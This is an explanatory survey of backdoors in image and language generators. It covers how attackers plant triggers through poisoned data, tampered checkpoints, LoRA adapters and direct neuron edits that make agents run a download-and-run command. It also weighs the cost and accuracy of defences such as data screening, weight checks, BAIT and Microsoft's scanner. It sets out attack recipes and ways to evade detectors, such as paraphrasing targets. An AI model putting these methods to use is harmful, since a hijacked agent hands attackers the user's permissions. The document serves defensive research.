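# Cost-efficient detection and repair of backdoors in generative models

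## What a backdoor is and the three stages of defence

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally unless an input contains the trigger, which may be a character, word, phrase or visual pattern. The trigger makes the model produce the target, an output the attacker chose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

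Generative models, which produce images, text or computer commands, are an attractive place to hide a backdoor. Many people run models that they downloaded from public sites and did not train, and ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor because the testers would have to include the trigger by chance. The harm ranges from a prank image to a hijacked computer. As Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras*, an AI agent that runs its own commands needs to produce only one short line that downloads and runs a script, and the attacker then has every permission the agent has.

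Finding an unknown trigger and repairing the model take far more computation than a quick test for signs of a backdoor. Defenders can therefore run the quick test on every model and search for triggers and make repairs only in the models it flags. How much computation this saves depends on how much the quick test uses and how many false alarms it raises.

### How an attacker plants a trigger

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) demonstrates a backdoor in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The trigger is the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin "o" but has a different character code. When a prompt about boats on a lake contains the Cyrillic letter, the model generates pictures of the singer Rick Astley instead of boats. The victim doesn't have to type the letter, since an attacker could offer a prompt-improving tool that inserts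 it.

The attack changes only the text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers. Struppek and colleagues took two identical copies of it, froze one and trained the other. On a clean prompt, the trained copy should output the same numbers as the frozen copy. On a prompt with the trigger, it should output the numbers that the frozen copy gives for the attacker's target description. Training minimises the sum *utility loss + β × backdoor loss*, where the utility loss measures the mismatch on clean prompts, the backdoor loss measures it on triggered ones, and β sets the weight of the backdoor loss. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes and required no images, only a collection of English text.

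In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in language models through the training data alone. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, the word fragments from which language models build text. The trigger was the word "SUDO", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. After training, the models wrote gibberish when the trigger appeared and coherent text otherwise. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although these documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. It failed with 100 documents. A different trigger switched a model's output from English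 to German.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, so 250 is a poor guide to how many poisoned samples a more elaborate backdoor would need. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended more on the number of poisoned samples than on their share of the data.

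Poisoning data suits an attacker who can publish material that others will collect, but an attacker with access to the model itself has quicker routes. In the Rick Astley attack, the attacker passes on a tampered checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and checkpoints as ways to hijack coding agents. An attacker can also use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file of extra weights that adapts a large model to a new style or subject. The VillanDiffusion attack, a test case in *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), hides the trigger in a LoRA and leaves the text encoder unchanged. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) adds personalisation methods, which teach an image model a new subject from a few samples and can teach it a backdoor in the same way.

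An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes EvilEdit, an attack on image generators that changes a small number of parameters and uses no data. For language models, Zeng and colleagues rewrote neurons in the last feed-forward block, choosing ones that barely affect ordinary output. Each rewritten neuron forces one token of the target, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons. In one 8-billion-parameter model, rewriting seven neurons produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the clean ones. In a larger model, rewriting six neurons worked in at most 84% of triggered runs. The attacker needs write access to the weights, which could come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*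 (Pogorelec, 2026). Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. A direct edit leaves no poisoned samples, so even perfect screening of the training data would miss it.

### How the models produce images and text

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens and turns them into lists of numbers called embeddings. Generation starts from random noise, which in Stable Diffusion has the form of a compressed image, and the model's main network runs on it repeatedly, once per denoising step. In each step, cross-attention layers bring in the prompt by computing a map for each token that shows how strongly each region of the image draws on that token. The maps are given by M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q comes from the half-finished image, K comes from the token embeddings and d is the length of the vectors that the layer compares.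 After the last step, a decoder turns the result into pixels.

Generating an image usually takes about 50 denoising steps but only one run of the text encoder, so the denoising steps account for most of the computation. A test's overhead is the computation it needs beyond generating the output. Reading the cross-attention maps of an image that a user has already requested adds little overhead, but generating a second image for comparison doubles the computation.

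A language model produces text one token at a time. The network processes the prompt, using attention layers to weight earlier tokens by their relevance to the next one, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 forward passes. In an agent, surrounding software then extracts commands from the text and executes them.

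Some defences also need gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a weight or an input changed slightly. Computing them takes a backward pass, which by the usual rule of thumb requires about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. Retraining needs both passes for every example. Trigger inversion, which searches for an unknown trigger by adjusting an input until the model shows backdoor behaviour, also needs both. Microsoft's scanner uses only forward passes, which the company presents as an advantage.

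### Detection, localisation and repair

Defenders split the work into detection, localisation and repair. Detection methods depend on whether the defender tests training data, a finished model or incoming requests.

| Work | Takes in | Hands on | How often it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: screening training data | A training example | Suspect examples | For every training example |
| Detection: scanning | A whole model | A verdict, sometimes with candidate triggers | Once per model, before use |
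| Detection: screening requests | A request, often with signals from inside the model | Suspect requests | For every request |
| Localisation | A flagged request or model | The trigger, or the place in the model where the backdoor acts | For each flag |
| Repair | The model, usually with the trigger | A model on which the trigger no longer works | Once per confirmed backdoor |

In a service that answers a million requests a day, request screening runs a million times a day, whether or not the model has a backdoor. A scan that takes several hours may use less compute over the model's lifetime. Localisation can also clear false alarms, because a clean prompt contains no fragment that produces the attacker's target by itself. In principle, localisation could therefore serve as a detector too, but Wang and colleagues' *T2IShield* runs it only on flagged prompts because it is too slow to run on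 all of them.

Mistakes carry forward from one stage to the next. If screening misses a triggered request, localisation never searches it for the trigger. If localisation picks the wrong word, the repair changes how the model handles that word and leaves the backdoor working.

### What the defender can reach

A defender with the weights can inspect them, compute gradients and change the model. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access, and repair requires it. Microsoft's scanner also needs the model files, so it does not work on a proprietary model that customers can use only through an online interface.

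Some defenders can observe signals inside the model, such as cross-attention maps, neuron activations or token probabilities, but cannot alter the weights. They can screen requests and block suspicious ones. For a customer who receives only finished outputs, the main option is to reword a prompt and compare the results, and each comparison requires another generation.

Having the original weights also helps detection. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the neuron edit, as saying that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its unmodified version. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that works without the original. It caught most of the edited models but also flagged some clean ones, which is consistent with Papailiopoulos's warning about reliability.

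### How to score an attack and a test

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target. A good repair brings it close to zero without making the model perform worse on clean inputs. The remaining measures describe tests. To illustrate them, suppose a service screens all 10,000 requests it receives, 100 of which contain a trigger.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
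|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that contain a trigger, here 100/10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of triggered requests that the test catches, 90/100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean requests that the test wrongly flags, 495/9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are triggered, only 90/585, or about 15%. The other 85% or so are false alarms, so localisation would use most of its computing on clean prompts.

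Precision changes with the base rate even when the test stays the same. If half of the requests contained triggers, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 95%. Researchers often test on such balanced sets, so the precision they report is a poor estimate of precision on live traffic.

Most tests give each request a suspicion score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a request is flagged. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC includes thresholds that flag too many clean requests for any service to use, a test with a high AUROC may still catch few triggered inputs at a false positive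 rate of, say, 0.1%.

### From classifiers to generators

Defences have combined an input filter with model repair since 2019, when *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, did so for image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. For every label, the method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to all images. The attacker's label needs an unusually small pattern because the trigger works as a shortcut to it, and that pattern approximates the trigger.

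A filter then rejected images that activated the same neurons as the recovered pattern, as a stopgap until the model was patched. The patch either switched those neurons off or made the model unlearn the trigger by briefly retraining it on correctly labelled images, some stamped with the recovered pattern. Across six backdoored models, unlearning cut the attack success rate from at least 97% to below 7% and used one to two orders of magnitude less computing than retraining from scratch. A user could instead discard the model, but may have no replacement and no data to train one.

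The filter was less reliable. At a false positive rate of 5%, it missed under 2% of triggered images on four of the models, but 4.3% and 28.5% on two backdoored with a different attack. Wang and colleagues also tested it on equal numbers of clean and triggered images, which makes precision higher than it would be if triggered images were rarer.

*Neural Cleanse* also gives an early example of saving computing time with a quick first pass. The full search on a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours. Stopping the search early for every label took 35 minutes, and then running it in full on the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones for comparison took another 44. This shorter procedure found the same infected label in a quarter of the time.

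That search depends on a list of labels, which a generator does not have. For image generators alone, *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of target: a fixed image, a patch stamped onto the picture, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. The trigger can be in the prompt or in the starting noise. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) concludes that classifier defences do not transfer directly, and attributes this to the step-by-step generation, the high-dimensional compressed space and the text conditioning. Language models have a similar problem. Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and less well on a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, since insecure code can take many forms.

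With open-ended outputs, it can be hard to tell whether an attack worked. A classifier either gives the attacker's label or does not, but Struppek and colleagues found that a single success rate could not easily describe their altered images. Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o, another generative model, for much of the judging, which adds to the cost. Generation also takes more compute than classification. Trying 1,000 candidate triggers once each takes 1,000 forward passes on a classifier but about 50,000 denoising steps on an image generator, not counting the work of judging the images.

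## Screening training data and the price of retraining

Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model can try to remove poisoned samples before the model learns from them. Screening runs once per dataset, and the trainer can delete whatever the screen flags without finding the trigger or proving that a document is malicious. Deleting a harmless document matters little when hundreds of millions remain, but missing even a few poisoned ones can leave a backdoor in the model.

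### How few samples a filter can afford to miss

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, got the figure of 250 documents by training 72 language models from scratch. They used four model sizes and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough to backdoor both. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total.

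An attacker can respond to a filter by planting more documents. Suppose a trainer wants no more than 100 poisoned documents to remain, the number that failed in these experiments. The recall that the filter needs rises quickly with the number planted:

| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |
| 250,000 | 99.96% |

A filter with 98% recall would cut 250 poisoned documents to five, but it would cut 12,500 only to 250. A limit of 100 poisoned documents is not proven safe, since a different attack might need fewer.

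In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous target, a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data then turned the models into command-line agents but did not remove the backdoor. The most effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request could supply. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest agent issued the command at least once on 92.7% of triggered prompts. With a rare string of ten half-width East Asian full stops as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

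The team then reduced the poison for the rare string to 0.0005% of the tokens, or 2,500 documents. The agent still issued the command on 1.4% of triggered prompts, and on none without the trigger. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command on only 0.8% of triggered prompts, so the exact rate is unreliable. But at the original 0.1%, the corpus would contain about 500,000 poisoned documents, and a filter would have to catch 99.5% of them to get down to 2,500. This is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall.

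Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and the evidence on how much poison a backdoor needs in them is mixed. In *Malice in Agentland*, a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information with a success rate above 80%. An attack in *Kerkoporta* (2026), which made coding agents send out a file of shell settings, needed far more. When poisoned samples made up 10% or less of the fine-tuning data, the backdoor sometimes worked on inputs like those in the training set but never on unfamiliar ones. It worked better on unfamiliar inputs at higher shares, such as 25%. At 25%, a manual check of 20 randomly chosen examples would include a poisoned one 99.7% of the time, although the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

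In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned that poisoned post-training data and poisoned checkpoints can each lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. Data screening cannot detect a poisoned checkpoint, so a team that fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean data may still inherit a backdoor and needs to scan the model too.

### What ordinary web filters let through

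Developers already filter web text to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text an attacker could get past these filters by posting it in comment sections.

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4%. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with short poisoned question-and-answer pairs. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of these pairs. Of the documents, 28.8% then passed rules on length, repetition and symbols, 40.4% of those passed language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three filters. A poisoning attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) of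 ending up in the training data.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. These comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so planting the same backdoor may take more than 250 comments.

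The filters removed most of the poison, but only because they removed most pages with comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant change in that rate when they replaced the comments with poisoned ones. A quality filter selects for signs of useful writing, which a well-written poisoned comment also has.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed poison that relied on unnatural strings, including the kind that makes a model produce gibberish, but it preserved about two-thirds of the false claims that the researchers had planted in natural prose.

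### Rules and word lists

The cheapest screen is a text search, which runs on ordinary processors and needs no model. A trainer might search for invisible or look-alike characters, the markers that separate turns in a chat, or commands that download and run a script.

Filtering works when the poison has a recognisable form. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated a conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others were ordinary-looking technical texts, such as a note on a software change, which stated that the trigger leads to the command. These plain statements contain no chat markers for a filter to find, and they also worked better. With the file-path trigger, models trained on them produced the command on 92.7% of prompts, against 3.2% for models trained on the imitation conversations. With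 the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and zero.

The command itself still appears in every poisoned document, but genuine installation guides contain similar commands. A trainer who deleted every document containing such commands would lose material that a command-line agent needs.

### Small classifiers

A classifier uses the surrounding text, so it can avoid flagging documents that contain a suspicious word for innocent reasons. But it needs labelled training examples, which are hard to get for an attack nobody has seen yet.

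In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for pretraining data. They had plenty of examples because they were removing knowledge related to biological weapons rather than backdoors. A large language model extracted candidate terms from 15,231 scientific papers, and after further checks the list contained 6,178 terms. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Only 8.42% of the pretraining documents reached the classifier, which split long documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

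In tests, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, and 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Over a third of the test documents were relevant, a much higher share than on the open web, so its precision would be lower there.

Low precision did little harm to the model's general performance. In one version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word list flagged. The model's average on four general tests fell from 56.1% to 55.5%, while its average on questions about the unwanted biology fell from 39.7% to 29.9%. A false alarm here removes only one document from a very large set, whereas a false alarm in screening requests may set off a costly search for a trigger.

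The 98% recall may not be enough to prevent backdoors. A model trained on the missed 2% of documents about a subject will probably learn little about it, but the missed 2% of a large poisoning campaign may be enough to plant a backdoor. Checking the flagged documents by hand is also impractical. If 250 of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus were poisoned, a filter with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 20 million clean documents along with them.

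### Outlier tests on internal representations

Two methods from 2018, designed for classifiers, need no examples of the poison. Both use representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each input.

Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, starts with a network trained on the suspect data. For each label, it subtracts the average representation of the training images with that label from each image's representation, then finds the direction v in which the differences vary most. Each image i gets the score ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², where rᵢ is its representation and r̄ is the average. Poisoned images tend to score highest because the network has learned to represent the trigger strongly. The defender removes the top scorers and retrains the network.

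Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues tested on images and film reviews, splits the model's representations of the training examples with each label into two groups. The model labels clean examples by their content and poisoned ones by the trigger, so the two kinds tend to fall into separate groups. The method flags a group as possibly poisoned if it is unusually small.

Neither method transfers easily to a generative model. Web text has no labels to sort it by, and 250 poisoned documents among 410 million would make a very small cluster. The original spectral procedure also trains the network twice and runs it over all the data in between, which for a language model would take about 2.3 times the computation of a single training run. A small stand-in model would need less computation but might not learn the same backdoor.

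### Loss-based tests during training

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a training example. Image classifiers often learn the link between a trigger and its label faster than they learn to recognise ordinary pictures, so the loss on poisoned images drops early. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method from 2021, therefore sets aside the roughly 1% of examples with the lowest loss after an initial period of training, and later makes the model unlearn them.

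Training already computes the loss, so the test adds almost no computation. But the test depends on the model seeing the same examples repeatedly. Hu and colleagues made only one pass through their corpus, so there was no second pass in which a document's loss could have dropped.

A single pass over the training data can still expose crude poison. The random tokens in the gibberish attack are almost impossible to predict, so those documents should stand out by their high loss. A poisoned document written as a plausible note about a software change should have normal loss.

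### What screening costs

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, with 2ND for the forward pass and 4ND for the backward pass. Screening the same tokens with a model of n parameters needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2nD operations. Screening therefore uses about n/(3N) times as much compute as training, a ratio that depends on the sizes of the two models and not on the amount of data.

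For an 8-billion-parameter model, the costs work out as follows:

| Screening step | Calculation | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100-million-parameter screener reads everything | 0.1 / (3 × 8) | 0.4% |
| 8-billion-parameter judge reads the 5% flagged | 0.05 × 8 / (3 × 8) | 1.7% |
| Both steps together | | 2.1% |
| The same judge reads everything | 8 / (3 × 8) | 33% |

The judge reads only the 5% of the data that the screener flags, but it accounts for four-fifths of the computation in the two-step process. If the screener flagged 1%, the total would fall to 0.75%. These figures assume that the judge outputs a one-word verdict; writing out its reasoning would take more computation. Rewriting the whole corpus takes far more, because the model has to both read and write every token. With an 8-billion-parameter rewriter, that would take about two-thirds as much computation as the training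 itself.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, which took 3.14 × 10²² operations. This is 8.32ND rather than 6ND, mainly because their software saved memory by repeating parts of the forward pass. The filtering setup that used the most compute added 0.83% to this total. About two-thirds of that addition came from using large language models to label and write training examples for the classifier. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took only about 0.25% of the model's training operations. Since the examples need preparing only once, their share would shrink in a longer training run.

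Screening took up a much larger share of machine time than of operations. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, while training took 15,632. Screening thus used 18% as many processor-hours as training, over 20 times its share of the operations, probably because text searches and small classifiers leave powerful processors idle much of the time. A trainer who rents processors by the hour should therefore treat the figures in the table as a minimum, or run the word search on cheaper machines.

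### Retraining and restarting

If a backdoor turns up after training, the trainer can remove the poisoned documents and retrain from scratch. This takes another 6ND operations, plus the search for those documents, because retraining on the same data would plant the backdoor again. The search is easier the second time if the trainer knows the trigger or the target, since a text search can find the attacker's web address, for instance.

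Two-step screening at 2.1% of the training cost pays for itself, roughly, if it lowers the chance of a full retraining by more than 2.1 percentage points. Counting the harm that a backdoor might do before anyone finds it would also strengthen the case for screening.

Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the poison entered training takes less compute than retraining from scratch. If the checkpoint dates from a fraction s of the way through training, the remaining training takes (1 − s) × 6ND FLOPs, so the saving is large when the poison arrived late. The *Deep Ignorance* models, for example, finished their training on a separate mixture of 50 billion tokens. A trainer who found poison only in that mixture could return to the preceding checkpoint and repeat 9% of the training. If the poison was in a small fine-tuning dataset, the trainer could return to the pretrained model and repeat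 even less.

Poisoned documents from the web are usually spread through the whole corpus, so almost no checkpoint is clean. If 250 of them are in random order, the first appears after about 0.4% of training on average. A trainer could instead restart from a checkpoint trained on some poisoned documents but too few to form a backdoor. By 40% of the way through training, the model would have been trained on about 100 of the 250, and finishing the run on cleaned data would take 60% of the compute of a full retraining.

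Two findings by Souly and colleagues make this plausible. Backdoors took hold after a similar number of poisoned documents at every model size, and further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. How quickly it weakened varied with how the poison had been mixed into the data, so the trainer would still need to test the model afterward.

Restarting also depends on what the developer kept. To continue a run exactly, the trainer needs the model's weights, the training code, the data and the optimiser state (a record of recent updates used to compute the next ones). For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weights and optimiser state take up roughly 110 gigabytes per checkpoint. The open Pythia models come with all of this, so Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia training from the halfway point. Most people who download a model get only the final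 weights, so they can't restart its training and have to rely on scanning the model or fine-tuning the backdoor away.

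## Scanning a downloaded language model before using it

Someone who downloads a language model usually gets the weights and the tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens), but not the training data or a copy known to be clean. A scan therefore has to find signs of a backdoor in those files alone. The scans that need the least compute read the weights without running the model. Others run it on a set of test prompts, and those that need the most compute search for the trigger or the target.

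### Checks that read only the weights

Researchers have tested weight-only checks mainly on LoRA adapters. An adapter contains only the changes that fine-tuning made, so a check does not have to find those changes among billions of other weights. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage approach to catching backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so research papers that report their test models and error rates are better evidence of how well such checks work.

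One of these papers is by Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, so the weight change that teaches it should be concentrated in a few directions. An adapter adds a matrix ΔW = BA to a weight matrix of the original model, where B and A are thin matrices. Their shared width r, called the rank, was 16 in the main tests. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ measure how strongly ΔW acts along each of its r independent directions. For each matrix, the method computes five numbers:

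- σ₁, the strength of the strongest direction
- the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the change
- σ₁ / Σσⱼ, the strongest direction's share of the total
- the entropy −Σπⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ, which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are extreme

The scan computes 20 numbers from four attention matrices in a single layer, and a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) combines them into a score. The team calibrated the classifier separately for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each family. It then correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in a new test set for each family.

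The check needs very little computation. For matrices about 3,000 numbers wide, it takes roughly a billion arithmetic operations, fewer than a 3-billion-parameter model uses to process one token. Most of the work is in the calibration, because someone has to train hundreds of adapters for each base model. A site that hosts thousands of adapters could spread that work over many checks, but someone checking a single adapter could not.

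The perfect score probably overstates how well the check would work on adapters from strangers. The same team trained all the adapters, and the clean test adapters used the same datasets as the calibration set, with different random seeds. The backdoored adapters used only two triggers, and the attacker did not try to evade the check. Even without those problems, the false positive rate could still be about 6%, because the test included only 50 clean adapters.

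In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found that a weight-only check can stop working on a different model. The test adapters turned a language model into a filter that labels prompts as malicious or harmless. With 25 poisoned examples, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard, made the filter label malicious prompts harmless every time. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the variation in the size of the weight change from matrix to matrix perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones.

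On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed used in training affected the weights more than the poison did. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and recalibrate, but Lelle found no such fix for the larger model.

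Lelle's second test runs the model with various prefixes in front of prompts and measures how often they change the answer. Thresholds set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model also worked on the 7-billion-parameter one and on a small Llama model. When the prefixes included something similar to the trigger, the test made no errors. Without such a prefix, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters and flagged no clean ones.

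Similarity to the trigger is hard to predict. Adapters trained on one RFC reference responded to other RFC references 96% of the time, but to references to ISO and other standards only 17% of the time. A defender would therefore need to guess some of the trigger's actual words. The two tests work well together where the weight check is reliable. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the weight check caught every backdoored adapter that the prefixes missed.

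### Why the search for a trigger explodes

After a suspicious score, the defender still doesn't know what any backdoor does or what triggers it. Trigger inversion can find both, but a language model has no list of labels like the one *Neural Cleanse* works through, so the defender has to search for the target as well as the trigger.

Suppose the defender has clean prompts x₁, x₂ and so on. Let b be the trigger and a = (a₁, …, aₘ) the target, a sequence of m tokens. The search tries to minimise

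L(a, b) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, xᵢ + b).

The loss is low when adding the trigger b to any of the prompts makes the model very likely to write the target a. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are over 3 quadrillion possible triggers of three tokens. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative has only two targets, but a generative model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10³¹ possible targets of seven tokens, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

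Gradients are less useful for finding triggers in language models than in image models, because an optimiser can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a token outright. The same trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the target in order. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard optimisers on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a planted backdoor. After 1,000 steps the loss was still about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target. Across a larger set of models, five methods of this kind took 15 to 32 minutes per model on average and reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

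### BAIT searches for the target

BAIT scans a model without searching for a trigger. A language model learns to predict each token of the target from the tokens before it as well as from the trigger. If the target appears only in poisoned samples, its opening words strongly predict the rest, so the model tends to complete the target when given its first token, even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this tendency. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model produces the target's t-th token when it has been given the earlier ones. Then

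Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)(1−β^(1/m)) / (|V|−1)],

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and α and β are the average probabilities that the model gives to the full target on triggered prompts and to the correct response on clean ones. The final term is usually negligible because its denominator is the vocabulary size, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, it falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the last. The derivation assumes that the trigger and target never occur in clean data, and the real probability can be lower when they do.

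The bound does not cover the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary:

1. Append the token to 20 clean prompts, as the start of the model's reply.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and compute the entropy of that average, which is high when the model has no clear favourite.
3. Abandon this starting token if the entropy is 1 or more. If it is 0.5 or less, add the most likely next token.
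4. For an entropy in between, look one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens, and add the one that leads to the most confident continuation.
5. Continue until the sequence ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities to get its score.
6. Flag the model if the best score from any starting token exceeds 0.9.

BAIT looks ahead because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of token probabilities. One test model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", BAIT estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token produced text about hiring a web developer and missed the backdoor. Looking ahead, BAIT found that "have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "are" had a probability of 0.17.

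In one comparison, looking ahead at every step took an average of 3,076 seconds per model. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead reduced this to 538 seconds, and both methods had a perfect AUROC.

The full evaluation covered 153 models. On 110 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that the team fine-tuned itself, half of them backdoored, BAIT's reported rates correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT made no errors on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters, though only eight of those were clean.

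Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. Models with about 7 billion parameters and 32,000 tokens took around five minutes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with about 128,000 tokens took 17 to 22 minutes, and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with 256,000 tokens took 40 minutes. The larger models took between 53 and 95 minutes. Shen and colleagues do not state the type or number of processors, so these times cannot be converted into GPU-hours.

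BAIT needs only the model's token probabilities, so a customer can run it on a proprietary model if the provider reveals them. BAIT detected all three OpenAI models that its developers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, although the service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the link between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering pieces of the target through clean responses. They had to alter 40% of the training data to bring BAIT's score down to 0.89, just below the threshold. The attack would be easy to notice, because the model's score on its ordinary task fell by a third and the target appeared in 9% of replies to clean prompts.

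Rewording the target was more effective. The team trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one propaganda message. For both paraphrase counts, BAIT caught the model when 20% of the data was poisoned but missed it at 10%, although at 10% the message appeared in only about half of the triggered replies. The team considers such a backdoor less harmful because it is unreliable. That is reasonable for propaganda, but an attacker who wants an agent to run a malicious command may need the backdoor to work only once.

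### Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which finds possible triggers in text that the model has memorised. Fine-tuned models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the backdoored models tested reproduced poisoned samples more accurately than clean ones. The trigger therefore often appears in what a backdoored model writes when it has no real prompt to answer.

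The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text resembling the messages and replies it was trained on. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for picking tokens, to get varied output. On average, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

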